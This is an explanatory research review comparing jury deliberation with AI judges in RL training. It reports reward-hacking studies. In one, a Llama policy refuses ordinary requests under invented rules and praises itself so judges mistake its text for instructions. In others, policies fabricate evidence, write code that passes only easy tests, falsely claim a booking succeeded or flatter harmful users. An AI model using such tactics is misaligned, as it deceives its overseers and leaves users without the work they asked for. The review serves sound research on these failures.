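| Identity (a logical judge would agree) | 20 | 2.3% | +1.8% |
| Authority (an expert approved the work) | 18 | 2.5% | +1.5% |
| Flattery (the judge is perceptive) | 16 | 1.2% | +0.4% |
| Majority (most people agree) | 11 | 1.4% | −0.7% |
| Pity (the writer struggled) | 7 | 0.9% | −1.0% |

These effects are small. Even the appeal to consistency added only about 0.1 points out of 5. The choice of judge made a much bigger difference. On one benchmark, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the wrong solutions an average of 4.2, while GPT-4o gave them 2.9. Wrong solutions could earn partial credit because the instructions also mentioned clarity and completeness.

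Some judges penalised overselling. Claims that most people agreed with a solution lowered the scores GPT-4o gave on all six benchmarks, by 4.5% on average. Across all seven appeals and six benchmarks, its scores rose in only 14 of 42 combinations and fell slightly on average. But the less conspicuous appeal to reciprocity raised them on five of the six benchmarks. Overselling worked on another judge, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. An appeal to consistency alone raised its scores by about 2.4% and an appeal to identity by 1.5%, but the two together raised them by 7.8%.

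Hwang and colleagues also had this Qwen model compare pairs of solutions, with an appeal added to only one of them. The appeal to consistency increased that solution's share of wins from 36% to 42%. Nearly all of the increase came from pairs that the judge had previously called ties. This fits the prediction that presentation matters most in close cases, although the test used one judge and 100 questions.

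The experiment used only wrong solutions, so it can't show whether the appeals would have helped correct solutions as much. It also didn't test adding a neutral sentence, so part of the effect might come from the extra text rather than its message.

### Larger judges, warnings and reasoning

Larger judges weren't reliably harder to persuade. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the appeal to consistency raised scores by about 8% at 3 and 7 billion parameters, 2.4% at 14 billion and 4% at 72 billion. GPT-4o's scores rose in more combinations than those of the smaller GPT-4o mini. But the largest increase came from a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters, which raised its scores on one benchmark by 53% when a solution claimed an expert's approval.

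Hwang and colleagues tried two ways to make the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge less susceptible to persuasion. Telling it to ignore attempts at persuasion weakened some appeals, including those to consistency, but not appeals to identity or reciprocity. Asking it to reason before scoring tended to make persuasion more effective, because the judge worked the persuasive language into its justification. Cai and colleagues found a slight improvement when they asked judges to reason about answers that came with explanations, so the effect of reasoning may depend on the judge or the kind of persuasion. Neither experiment used judges trained to reason about their verdicts.

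### Newer judges

Most of the models in that study are now old, but newer ones haven't clearly solved the problem. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) gave judges twelve bias tests and counted how many verdicts changed beyond what chance would explain. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 14.0 of 100 verdicts, GPT-4o changed 8.7, and the median for five judges from 2026 was 9.7. The average is only a rough guide to the effect of presentation, because some of the tests measure biases that the model being graded can't exploit, such as the order in which the judge sees two answers.

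Results for individual kinds of presentation are also mixed. Cai and colleagues, who tested models from 2026, found that more rhetorical explanations were no more misleading than plain ones. Credibility may have a larger effect. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled one of two responses as human-written and the other as AI-written, then swapped the labels. On LitBench, a test of creative writing, the swap shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and a Gemini model's by 22% toward whichever response had the human label. Labels naming an expert had an even larger effect. On the study's other dataset, swapping the human and AI labels shifted verdicts by only 3–6%. The prediction about ambiguity implies a large effect in creative writing, which has no correct answer, but the two datasets may differ in other ways.

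### How training could use small effects

All of these experiments used fixed judges, and no model had been trained to tailor the text to them. Zhou's training experiment comes closest to testing that case, but it did not isolate the effect of presentation.

A small effect on a fixed judge could become a large one in training, because GRPO magnifies small differences in score. If eight outputs are equally good and the judge gives an extra 0.1 points to the four that contain an appeal, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, just as they would if the appeal were worth two points. Real differences in quality would usually hide such a small bonus in any one group, but the bonus always pushes in the same direction over thousands of groups.

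A judge that penalises overselling would not necessarily make the policy more honest, because training would remove only the appeals that the judge recognises. A policy trained on GPT-4o's scores would probably stop claiming that most people agree with it, but might keep remarking on how carefully it had worked.

Researchers could test the prediction about ambiguity by training one policy on questions the judge can solve and another on questions it can't, then measuring the accuracy of both against known answers. If the prediction is right, the second policy should learn to use more persuasive language, and removing that language should lower its scores more than the first policy's.

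## Whether deliberation protects the judge

Deliberation can mean a jury's discussion or one person's private thinking. A reasoning judge deliberates in the second sense, as a single model that writes out its reasoning and then gives a score. Either kind might protect a verdict from advocacy, because both leave time to notice a flaw. But a judge that reasons alone has nobody to correct its mistakes, as jurors can for each other.

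### What discussion does to a jury's verdict

In *Jury Decision Making* (2001), Devine, Clayton and colleagues reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries, about two-thirds of which used mock juries. One of the most reliable findings is that discussion seldom changes the outcome. Kalven and Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials to reconstruct their first ballots, and found that the verdict most jurors favoured at the start became the jury's verdict more than 90% of the time.

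Discussion helps juries with facts. Devine and colleagues conclude that juries are fairly good at going over the evidence and catching their members' factual errors. But juries often misunderstand the law, and discussion doesn't correct this.

If the initial majority nearly always wins, discussion can also magnify a bias. Suppose that 12 jurors form their opinions independently, the larger side always prevails, and ties are equally likely to go either way. In an evenly balanced case, each juror has a 50% chance of favouring conviction, and the jury has a 50% chance of convicting. If a hostile newspaper story raises each juror's chance by 10 points, to 60%, the jury's chance rises by about 25 points, to 75%. When the evidence of guilt is weak, the same story might raise each juror's chance from 10% to 20%, but the jury's chance would rise only from almost zero to about 1%.

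Real jurors hear the same evidence, so their opinions aren't independent, and roughly one jury in ten reverses its initial majority. Still, the calculation fits the pattern in the review, where pretrial publicity and similar influences affect juries most when the evidence is of moderate strength and have little effect when it is very weak or very strong.

Discussion itself can also shift a judgment. In *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences* (1992), Diamond and Casper had people called for jury service watch a recorded price-fixing trial. Deliberation appeared to increase the damages the juries awarded. The jurors also followed the trial judge's instructions more often when the judge explained the reasons for them.

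### One model thinking alone

The arithmetic of majorities doesn't apply to a single chain of reasoning, because there are no votes to count. The rise in awards has no obvious counterpart either, since a single judge doesn't have to reconcile its figure with those of other jurors. The benefit for facts could partly carry over, because a judge that rereads an output may notice an error it missed. But a model that checks its own work still has the same blind spots, and it lacks the different memory and knowledge that another juror would bring.

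Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, measured how often reasoning corrects a model's first answer by having Qwen3-8B answer questions immediately and then again with full reasoning. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model reasoned its way to the same wrong answer 26% of the time on a broad knowledge test and 62% of the time on questions about short narratives. A much larger model did about the same. Some of this repetition is expected, because a tempting wrong answer will mislead a model both times, and some errors will match by chance when a question has few options.

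The model was also a poor critic of its own reasoning. When Shen and Yao asked it to choose between its final answer and a different one it had reached partway through, it picked the final answer more than 95% of the time. On the narrative questions, it never picked the earlier answer when only that answer was right.

Sampling several answers from one model and taking the most common doesn't necessarily help either. Shen and Yao show that the result depends on

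truth margin = p − κ(1 − p)

where p is the chance that a vote is correct and κ is the share of wrong votes that go to the most popular wrong answer. If the margin is positive, more votes make the right answer more certain to win. If it is negative, they make the wrong one more certain. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time. If half its wrong votes agree, the margin is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = +0.1. If 80% of them agree, it is −0.08.

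A judge that only accepts or rejects an output can be wrong in just one way, so κ is 1 and the margin becomes 2p − 1. If a persuasive wrong output fools the judge 60% of the time, p is 0.4 and the margin is −0.2. Asking the judge many times and taking the majority verdict would then almost certainly lead to the wrong output being accepted, just as the jury magnified the newspaper's influence.

Consulting other models can correct errors that one model misses. When a model's partway and final answers disagreed, Shen and Yao had three models from other developers solve the question without seeing either answer. This raised accuracy in 12 of 14 comparisons. On a test that requires combining several facts, a small Qwen model's accuracy rose from 59.0% to 66.0%. Shen and Yao also tried a method closer to a jury, in which four models read each other's answers, revised their own once and then voted.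 Accuracy on the same test was 61.3% with this method. Across all seven tests the gap was smaller, with 73.8% accuracy without discussion and 72.6% with it. These models were answering questions rather than judging outputs. In Zhou's experiments, every member of a mixed panel saw the policy's answer, and the panel still accepted many wrong answers.

It is also unclear whether more reasoning reduces human-like biases. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models 30 management decisions, each with and without an irrelevant influence such as an arbitrary number. The reasoning models' choices shifted by 3% of the answer scale more than those of comparable non-reasoning models, but that difference could easily be chance. Within each model, longer reasoning did not reliably make the shifts smaller. However, some models hardly varied how long they reasoned. GPT-5.1 used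 about 117 tokens whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192.

A simple instruction to restate every number in the problem before answering looked more promising. When Kraishan gave the models this instruction, anchoring fell on all five of the problems that tested for it, but with so few problems the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

### Reasoning judges on fixed tests

The cleanest test of whether reasoning helps a judge compares the same model with reasoning switched on and off. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) did this with small Qwen3 models on pairs of responses where one was known to be better. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average. Its accuracy rose from 60% to 79% on difficult chat requests, but only from 84% to 88% on safety questions, where giving it written criteria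 without reasoning worked better, at 95%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below chance on the difficult chat requests even with reasoning.

Jayarao and colleagues then added irrelevant cues, such as a claim that most people preferred one response, or padding in the worse response. The 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict about 91% of the time with reasoning and 85% without. With padding alone, the figures were 83% and 74%. Part of the improvement with reasoning may have little to do with bias, because an unsure judge may change its verdict when asked again, and this measure counts those changes too.

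Results for larger models are less consistent. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, compared two reasoning models with closely related models that answer directly. They falsely told each judge that most people preferred the worse of two responses. The table shows how much accuracy fell, averaged over four sets of human or AI preferences.

| Judge | Reasons before its verdict | Points of accuracy lost |
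|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.3 trained on R1's reasoning | Yes | 27.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | No | 36.5 |
| GPT-4o | No | 7.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning gives no better protection on such preferences. But on average, both reasoning models lost less accuracy than their non-reasoning counterparts, which suggests that reasoning gives some protection. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, lost far less than any of them, so other differences between models clearly matter more. On questions with factual answers, the false majority did little harm to either kind of judge.

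The judges' written reasoning shows how a bias can survive careful thought. Wang and colleagues describe reasoning models that began with an independent assessment, noticed that it conflicted with the supposed majority view, and gradually revised their criteria until the two agreed, though the finished reasoning still looked independent.

Wang and colleagues also found that placing a phrase that imitates a pause for thought between two answers made some judges favour the later one more strongly. They had expected this of reasoning models, which learn from texts where the final answer follows a long reflection. But DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, showed the same effect, so the cause may be training data that the models share.

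In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of biases. They altered pairs of responses in 12 ways and measured what percentage of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong. The rate was 11.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 12.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 35.2% for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. They credit reasoning with part of the difference. But Kimi K2, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, had a rate of 12.4%.

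The totals also combine biases that a policy could learn to exploit with biases that it couldn't. Kimi did much worse than R1 when the two responses swapped places, but a policy can't control their order. Seven of the other alterations changed things that a policy could write into its output, such as length, confident tone, citations, formatting and specific detail. Kimi resisted six of these seven better than R1 did. The two models differ in many ways, so this doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge more vulnerable to advocacy. But a reasoning judge's good overall score may come partly from resisting biases that a policy couldn't exploit.

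*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* compared ordinary AI judges, which wrote a short explanation, with models that write nothing and return only a probability for each option. When shown a false claim that a majority preferred the worse response, the judge Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 of 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain. Two probability-only models built from it changed 26 and 27. The missing explanation may be why, but these models were also trained differently. An emotional tone swayed both kinds of judge.

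The same comparison showed that a cue often changes a judge's probability without changing its verdict. This matters in training if the reward depends on that probability.

### How Liu and colleagues tested reasoning in training

These tests all used fixed judges, whereas Liu and colleagues trained policies against both kinds of judge. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI whose written reasoning researchers can read. It scored outputs from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges.

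The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning ones learned to predict the gold-standard judge's score directly. The reasoning ones learned to imitate its written reasoning as well, a technique called distillation. They then practised scoring through reinforcement learning, with

reward = 1 − (judge's score − gold-standard score)² ÷ 81

A judge earned 0.99 if its score was one point off, 0.89 if it was three points off, and −1 if it gave no valid score. In practice, this stage mainly taught the judges to finish their reasoning and give a usable score.

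Liu and colleagues then trained three policies, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and two Qwen models with 7 billion and 4 billion, for up to 1,200 steps. A full run took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, half of which ran the judge. At intervals, both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b scored each policy's answers to requests it hadn't trained on.

Non-reasoning judges of every size led to reward hacking. With the largest of them, Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of penalty on the policy for moving away from its starting point, but none prevented the hacking.

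The results looked far better under the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The policies earned almost the highest possible reward from their training judges, and their gold-standard scores also rose. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, reasoning made the eventual decline in gold-standard scores milder but didn't stop it.

Gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the policies had found effective strategies after a long period of exploration.

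GRPO can produce such a jump because it strongly rewards a rare success. Suppose seven outputs in a group of eight score 5 and one scores 9. The average is 5.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.3, so the successful output gets an advantage of about +2.6, the largest possible in a group of eight. Once a policy produces a strategy that earns a 9, training can quickly make it common. But a sudden rise could come from a new skill as easily as from a new trick, so the researchers had to read the outputs to find out which it was.

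### What the policies had learned to write

The Llama policy had learned to refuse the task. It wrote that a rule forbade the user's request, made up the text of that rule to fit the request exactly, and praised its refusal as correct. It also made its answer appear to end early, so that the praise could look like someone else's comment. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 of its outputs and found the same strategy throughout.

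In one case, a user asked for a short essay about habits that help people succeed, and the policy refused, citing an invented rule. In its written reasoning, the judge, gpt-oss-120b, treated the rule as real and concluded that refusing was right. It found no sign of manipulation and gave the output a 9.

The high scores therefore don't show quality. The user made an ordinary request and got no essay, on the basis of a rule that didn't exist, so the output was close to worthless as a response to the task. Policies trained on non-reasoning judges fooled only the judge they trained on, while the Llama policy, trained on a reasoning judge, fooled both that judge and the gold-standard judge. Without an independent check, nobody can tell how much of the slow early rise in scores reflected better work.

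### Which features of the judge mattered

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out what produced the high gold-standard scores. The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of outputs, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The last column shows how gpt-oss-120b scored the policies trained with each judge.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold-standard scores |
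|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Fell by the end |
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, distilled reasoning (about 980 tokens) | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, medium reasoning (about 200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning, but lower on average than with long |
| 8B, short reasoning (about 43 tokens) | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking |
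| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | Fell by the end |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Fell by the end |

Agreement on fixed outputs poorly predicted what happened in training. The judge with written criteria had the highest agreement in the table, yet policies still learned to exploit it. gpt-oss-120b itself wrote those criteria, with a separate list for each request. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than a point in agreement but led to opposite outcomes.

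Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs both long reasoning and access to the gold-standard judge's reasoning during its training. They suggest that supervising each step of a judge's thinking may be better than supervising only its final score.

A less encouraging explanation of the same results is that distillation and long reasoning made the policy's deception carry over to the gold-standard judge, without making the training judge harder to fool. A judge that has learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b, the gold-standard judge, probably shares its weaknesses, so a trick that works on one should also work on the other. A judge trained in another way has more weaknesses of its own, and tricks that exploit those would lower the gold-standard score.

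The Llama policy's refusals support this explanation for its final scores. The explanation might be incomplete, because longer reasoning could also have blocked simpler tricks early in training. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to repeat the comparison on tasks with known answers.

### Warnings in the judge's instructions

Liu and colleagues had seen manipulative outputs in preliminary runs, so they added safeguards to the judge's instructions. They marked where the output began and ended, and told the judge to check for content designed to win a high score and to rate any such output as very poor. The Llama policy developed its strategy despite these safeguards.

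The researchers then made several attempts to fix this by changing the format, content and structure of the gold-standard judge's instructions and adding rules aimed at this strategy. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, still failed to detect it, although OpenAI had trained that model to resist text posing as instructions.

Warnings have worked better against simpler cues. On one dataset, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 63%, but it fell to 50% when Wang and colleagues added false claims about what most people believed. Telling the model to form its own view before considering what others thought raised its accuracy to 68%. But a researcher had written that cue in advance, while the Llama policy's strategy had persisted through hundreds of rounds of selection against a judge that was checking for manipulation.

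The original warning covered what the judge should do about manipulation but not how manipulation might work. Jurors in Diamond and Casper's study followed instructions better when the instructions came with an explanation, so an explanation might also help an AI judge, though neither experiment tested that.

### Success with another judge

The strategy also worked on a judge not used in training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark on which an AI judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. In creative writing, the Llama policy, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). Only OpenAI's o3 scored higher (92.4%). On the benchmark's difficult technical requests, the Llama policy scored only 39.1%.

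Liu and colleagues trained another Llama policy with a reasoning judge that compared outputs in pairs. After a correction for style, the policy scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the technical requests, almost equal to o3. Its uncorrected scores were 99.2% and 97.2%.

This policy used a related strategy. It added requirements to the user's request, met them in its answer, and repeatedly praised that answer. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as the user's own, which counted against a rival that had answered the actual request.

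For technical requests, Arena-Hard requires the judge to write its own answer before assessing the two responses, although it can already see them. In Zhou's experiments, a similar precaution almost eliminated false acceptances in school mathematics, where the judge could check whether its short answer matched the policy's. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 still had to decide which of two long responses was better, and one of them had changed what the request appeared to be.

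The strategy didn't work equally well for every policy. The two Qwen policies did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the starting models. The benchmark results therefore show that training with a reasoning judge can produce outputs that deceive an unfamiliar judge, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Whether this is advocacy

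Some of what the Llama policy wrote fits the definition of advocacy. The invented rule gave the judge a reason to approve the refusal, and the self-praise may have left a good impression. But part of the strategy depended on the judge mistaking the policy's text for its own instructions, which isn't persuasion by argument.

Liu and colleagues did not measure how much each part contributed. One test would be to show the judge the same outputs with every line labelled as the policy's own. If the judge still approved, the argument itself would be persuasive. If the scores fell sharply, confusion about the source would be the main cause. The judges' reasoning suggests this confusion mattered a good deal, since gpt-oss-120b accepted the invented rule as binding and GPT-4.1 mistook the added requirements for the user's.

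The policy left the work undone and gave the judge a false standard for assessing it. This also departs from the story model, which would lead one to expect a false but convincing account of good work. The policy interfered with the stage at which jurors learn what the verdicts mean, rather than the one at which they build a story.

Courts make this kind of interference difficult. The trial judge states the law, the lawyers argue about how it applies, and jurors can see who is speaking. An AI judge receives its instructions, the user's request and the policy's output as a single text, and must infer from the wording and markers where each one ends. Jury research offers little evidence about what happens when a lawyer can pass off an argument as the law.

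The closest parallel from jury research may be that jurors correct one another's factual errors but continue to misunderstand the law. So in both settings, deliberation doesn't reliably correct mistakes about the standard for the verdict. The causes differ, though, because jurors struggle to understand a real rule written in abstract language, while gpt-oss-120b readily understood a fake one.

The jury comparison is therefore a better guide to training when the judge can reliably distinguish the policy's words from everything else. Liu and colleagues' experiment did not meet that condition, so it neither confirms nor refutes the prediction that a policy will learn to describe its work more persuasively.

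## Evidence from models trained on human ratings

Human raters are the closest equivalent to jurors in AI training. They read what a model writes, often in a hurry and with no way to check it, and their ratings shape what the model writes next. If jury research helps predict the results of any AI training, it should do so for training on human ratings.

### Convincing answers and correct ones

In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic examined sycophancy, which means seeking human approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user's mistake. They took 15,000 pairs of responses that human raters had already compared and used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices.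 Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters preferred. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthful responses.

A second test was more relevant to persuasion. A user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and the reply either agreed persuasively, corrected the user without explanation, or corrected the user and explained why. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive agreement above the bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison favors the agreement, since a bare correction isn't much help. But on the hardest misconceptions, the reward model also scored the agreement above the explained correction 45% of the time.

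Crowd-workers who compared the same replies usually chose the correction with an explanation, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Flattery can't explain their mistakes because they hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, although some may already have believed them. The persuasive but false replies were also unusually polished, because Sharma and colleagues had generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

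Training had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But it was somewhat sycophantic from the start, and using the same reward model to choose the best of 32 responses reduced some forms of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) later tested 13 versions of open models, saved at different stages of training. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every version that had gone through later training. That later training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the result doesn't isolate ratings as the cause.

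Measuring how often a model gives in to users doesn't show whether people believe its answers. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how people perceive the answers. To find out, researchers have to show people the outputs and compare their judgments with the truth.

### Reading and programming against the clock

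Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did this for two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the policy wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average. Both policies had 7 billion parameters.

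The rewards came from stand-ins for human judgment, not from the people who later evaluated the outputs. For reading, the stand-in was one of two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions, and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the model being trained earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check a program with two or three simple tests of their own. The experiment therefore tested whether tricks that work on these stand-ins also work on humans.

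For the reading task, 35 evaluators had the passage and three minutes to judge each answer. For programming, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on inputs they chose. They earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after training | False-positive rate, before → after training |
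|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' accuracy barely improved. With the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points, a figure that *The Policy Cliff* (2025) repeats, so the judge-truth gap widened by about 11 points. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so they don't reflect a change in the questions it missed. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either, since they used their full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy than on those from before training.

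Three minutes, however, is too short to read 5,000 tokens properly. Even before the model was trained, the evaluators' verdicts on the reading task were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, their verdicts were wrong more than 50% of the time.

Wen and colleagues also used the same method to train policies on the true answers. Accuracy rose, and the false-positive rate increased much less. In the reading task, these policies' arguments were often so unconvincing that evaluators said they were unsure. This suggests that the policies learned to mislead because of the flawed reward rather than because of reinforcement learning in general.

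### How the outputs misled people

In the reading task, the trained policy invented evidence, including statistics, or quoted the passage selectively. Before training, the policy also invented evidence, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical, and the policy sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it kept to one line of argument, and its fallacies were harder to spot.

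The story model predicts much of this. Jurors are more confident when an account is consistent and seems to cover the evidence, and the policy produced more such accounts after training on a substitute for human ratings. But Wen and colleagues identified these tactics by reading examples and the evaluators' comments. They didn't remove each tactic and ask the evaluators to judge again, so we don't know how much any one of them mattered.

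The wrong programs misled people differently. In several examples, they passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The policy's program for the same problem before training passed 58%, but it failed the evaluator's first test. Trained policies also wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, which made errors harder to find by reading. The policy was rewarded for passing easy tests and learned to pass them, including ones that people wrote afterwards. Little of this is advocacy in the ordinary sense, because the program contains no argument.

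### What a rerun found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and reran the reading experiment with the general reward model. At first they got the same result: the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained policies each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The training program cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story, which matches the list of inputs in Wen and colleagues' appendix. So the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have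 recognised it.

The critics then gave both models the full story. They also switched to a newer Llama model, had the policy reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. The reward rose with accuracy, and the hacking disappeared.

This seriously weakens the reading result, but it doesn't settle what caused the hacking. In a further run, Chandna and colleagues took the full stories away again and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the hacking did not return. The full stories therefore explain the large gain in accuracy, while the newer model or the new instructions may have been enough to stop the hacking. That is hard to reconcile with the critics' claim that the missing text alone caused the hacking. They also count a run as hacking only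 if accuracy falls while the reward rises, but a policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance isn't getting better at the task either.

Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were intentional. They said that a reward model without the text imitates people who don't have time to check a long text against every argument, and that many training programs cut off long inputs. They also noted that they had never instructed the policy to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper didn't mention these design choices. They add that the judges in the earlier research it drew on also couldn't read the whole story, but had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

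The critics did not repeat the human study, the runs with the task-specific reward model, or the programming experiment. They found that the training program had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, and that it limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

One finding holds despite the critique. The human evaluators had access to the story, which the reward model did not, yet they still accepted far more wrong answers after the policy was trained. Arguments that the policy had learned to write for a judge that couldn't check anything also persuaded people who could check a little. On the reading task, however, the rerun suggests that a competently built RLHF system might not produce such arguments.

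### When accuracy earns nothing

A reward model without access to the story will, on average, give right and wrong answers the same score. Correctness is then uncorrelated with the reward, so training can't favour it. Training instead favours arguments that sound convincing, because they score higher.

If only the judge has the story, lucky guesses earn more than unlucky ones, but the policy can't learn to guess better on a story it hasn't read. If only the policy has the story, it could answer correctly but would earn no extra reward for doing so. The policy can reliably earn reward through accuracy only if both it and the judge can find the correct answer. When neither can, as in most of the original reading experiment, accuracy competes least with persuasion as a way to earn reward. Zhou's experiment with a model trained on its own verdicts is similar, since the policy couldn't reason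 before answering and the judge rarely worked the problem out.

The rerun fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the critics gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Giving it to only one of them would show which matters more.

The same conditions can arise without a software fault. A rater who has three minutes for a long document, or doesn't know the field, is almost as badly placed to judge the work as the reward model without the story. As models take on longer and harder work, more raters will be in that position.

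### Users whose approval is the reward

A paid rater is told to judge quality, but a user who clicks a thumbs-up button only shows that they liked the answer. Developers get this user feedback free and in large amounts. Despite their criticism, Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that optimising for user feedback has already caused this in real products.

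In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a user asked for a booking, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when told about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

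This is advocacy, because the policy reported work it never did. Unlike the policy in the reading experiment, this one had access to the truth. But it couldn't make the booking, and admitting this lowered its reward. So when a task can't succeed, a judge's ignorance can be enough to make deception more rewarding than honesty.

In another setting, users talked to the policy as if to a therapist about something harmful they wanted to do, and the policy learned to encourage them. This is closer to flattery, because the users liked hearing that they were right. When only 2% of users rewarded this, the policy learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave everyone else proper advice. It then scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

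Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way. The policy normally has no information about the rater who will see its output, so it can only learn what works on raters in general. A policy that talks to its own judge can adapt to that judge, much as a trial lawyer can adapt to a jury by watching it.

Williams and colleagues tried to filter harmful conversations out of the training data with GPT-4o-mini. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the policy learned a less obvious way to avoid admitting the error. It began talking users out of booking, for instance by casting doubt on the trip.

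The researchers simulated the users and told them what to reward, so the experiment shows what training does if such users exist, but not how many there are. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers some evidence from real feedback on Anthropic's Claude.ai. It found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users in ways they would regret got more thumbs-up ratings than usual. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers didn't reliably discourage them either. But some people may want to hand over decisions, and the higher ratings don't show that training on them would make such conversations more common.

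### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case in a real product began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

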